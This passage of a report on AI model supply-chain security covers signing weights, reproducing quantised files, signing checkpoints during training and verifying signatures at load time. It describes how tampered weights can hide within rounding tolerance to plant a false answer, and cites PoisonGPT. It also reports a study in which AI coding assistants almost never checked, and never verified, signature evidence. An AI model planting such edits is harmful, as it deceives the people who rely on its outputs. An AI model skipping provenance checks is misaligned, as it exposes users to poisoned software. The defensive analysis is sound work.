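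Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The information on the model pages was enough to reproduce only one. They reproduced seven of the eight exactly once they also used the right compiler setting and the format of each matrix, which they could read from the published file.

They also needed a file of statistics on which weights matter most, which the publisher had released. When they recomputed one model's statistics from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to release this file too.

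If a check allowed for small rounding differences, an attacker could hide edits among them. In a model with 1.1 billion weights in the tested format, up to about 2 million small random edits could pass as ordinary variation. A more careful edit made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the researchers' three statistical tests detected it.

A compiler setting made the conversions agree across the tested machines in most cases, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, the setting was still not the default in llama.cpp, the program most GGUF makers use. Creators could avoid the problem by making and signing their own GGUF files.

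### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue shows a "Signed" label, but users have to install the checking program, fetch the signature and certificate, and run the check themselves. NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically compares checksums, which catches damaged downloads, but it also leaves signature checking to the user, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*.

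Cohere, a Canadian AI company, announced in October 2025 that it had signed all its Command models on Hugging Face (Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025)). OpenSSF lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the standard, but calls the work there an experiment. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed five hubs and found file scanning at Hugging Face and no documented security measures at the other four. They do not mention signature checks at any of the five.

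No one appears to have published a measurement of the share of models that are signed. As a rough comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion recorded changes to ordinary software code. The share among Hugging Face's millions of models is probably far lower, because model signing is much newer and only a few companies are known to sign routinely.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to establish where a model came from before testing its behaviour, and to record a missing signature as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

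Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a tool for unsigned models that compares the weights of two models to judge whether they share an origin. The tool can expose a false claim that a model was trained from scratch, but it would be little use against PoisonGPT, which was in fact derived from EleutherAI's model.

### Signing checkpoints during training

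If a creator signs only at release, an insider can alter the weights between the end of training and the signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Google (2025) also recommends signing during training, though its approach assumes that nobody has compromised the training machines.

Developers are discussing how to connect these signatures. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, ralphbean's proposal to the model-signing project, follows a model from training to Hugging Face and then to a company that uses it. In it, each signed statement identifies the model by a root hash, a single hash computed from the whole manifest. Sharif has drafted an internet standard that would also cover the training data and quantised copies, but no standards body has adopted it.

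Applied to a training run, the idea could work like this:

1. Each time the job saves a checkpoint, it signs a manifest of the files and includes the previous checkpoint's root hash.
2. On a restart, the job verifies the checkpoint before loading it.
3. The program that converts the last checkpoint for release signs a statement with the root hashes of its input and output.
4. The creator signs the published model and refers to that statement.

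An internal investigator could repeat the conversion and confirm that the release came from the signed checkpoint. Outsiders don't have the checkpoint, so they could check only that the creator's statements are consistent with each other. Like a hash chain, these checks would not reveal a sabotaged optimiser.

Hashing a large checkpoint is manageable if many machines share the work. At 500 MB per second, one machine would need 4.3 hours to hash a full Beam pretraining checkpoint, but the run's nodes could each hash their own part in seconds. The manifest would then list thousands of files but need only one signature. CoSAI also suggests splitting very large files into pieces that several processors can hash at once.

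In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) moved the hashing to the GPU. They report that hashing GPT-2 XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, can take 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, and that their system authenticated models up to 269 times faster than the processor-based method they compared it with. It can also sign a checkpoint before the weights leave GPU memory. If a separate program then copies the weights to storage, as in Beam's run, a later check would expose any change that program made.

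Protecting the signing key is harder than making signing fast. Gan and Ghodsi's system copies the private key into GPU memory, so an attacker inside the training job might steal it and sign altered checkpoints. A hardware device can keep the key from being stolen, but an intruder could still use the device to sign altered checkpoints.

Sigstore's temporary keys avoid a long-lived secret, but they make the job depend on a login service. Expired credentials once crashed Beam's run, and a job that needed a new certificate for each of about 1,890 checkpoints would have many more chances to fail. A cluster without internet access, like OpenAI's since October 2026, could not reach the public service. Competitors could also learn from the public log when a secret run was under way. A laboratory can run a private copy of Sigstore, but then outsiders can't inspect the log.

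A developer could reduce overhead by protecting routine checkpoints with an HMAC, which needs no outside service, and signing only the milestones and the final weights.

Creators also need to protect the account that uploads the model. Since June 2026, Hugging Face has let automated build systems publish without a stored access token, according to its *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). This removes a secret that programmers often leak, but it does not give users a signature to check.

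### Why loading tools should do the checking

Signatures have no effect if nobody checks them, and Nguyen and colleagues found no common practice among GitHub projects of checking where a model came from. AI assistants may not check either. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) gave assistants software packages with signatures and similar evidence of origin. The assistants opened that evidence in 16 of 2,114 trials and never verified it. The most expensive model tested opened none of it in 50 trials. The study covered software packages, not models, but its proposed remedy of having the installing program run the check every time applies to both.

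Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces one of the first tools that verify a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts. It works in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. However, Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that the tool checks only the jobs an administrator has marked, and only files that are already in place. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into the download component of KServe, a widely used program for serving models. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

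In Kliukovkin's tests, hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while reading the files again afterwards to hash them added up to 53%. Another program with access to the same storage could still change the files after the check, so the model should be read-only from then on.

Tool makers also have to decide what happens when a model has no signature. If the tool loads it, an attacker can avoid the check by deleting the signature file. If the tool refuses, most of Hugging Face becomes unusable, and people will turn the check off, as many already do with `trust_remote_code`. A loading tool could start by requiring signatures only from creators who sign everything. It would reject a Command model without Cohere's signature, for example, and load unsigned models from other creators with a warning. Its list of expected signers would have to come from somewhere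 other than the hub.
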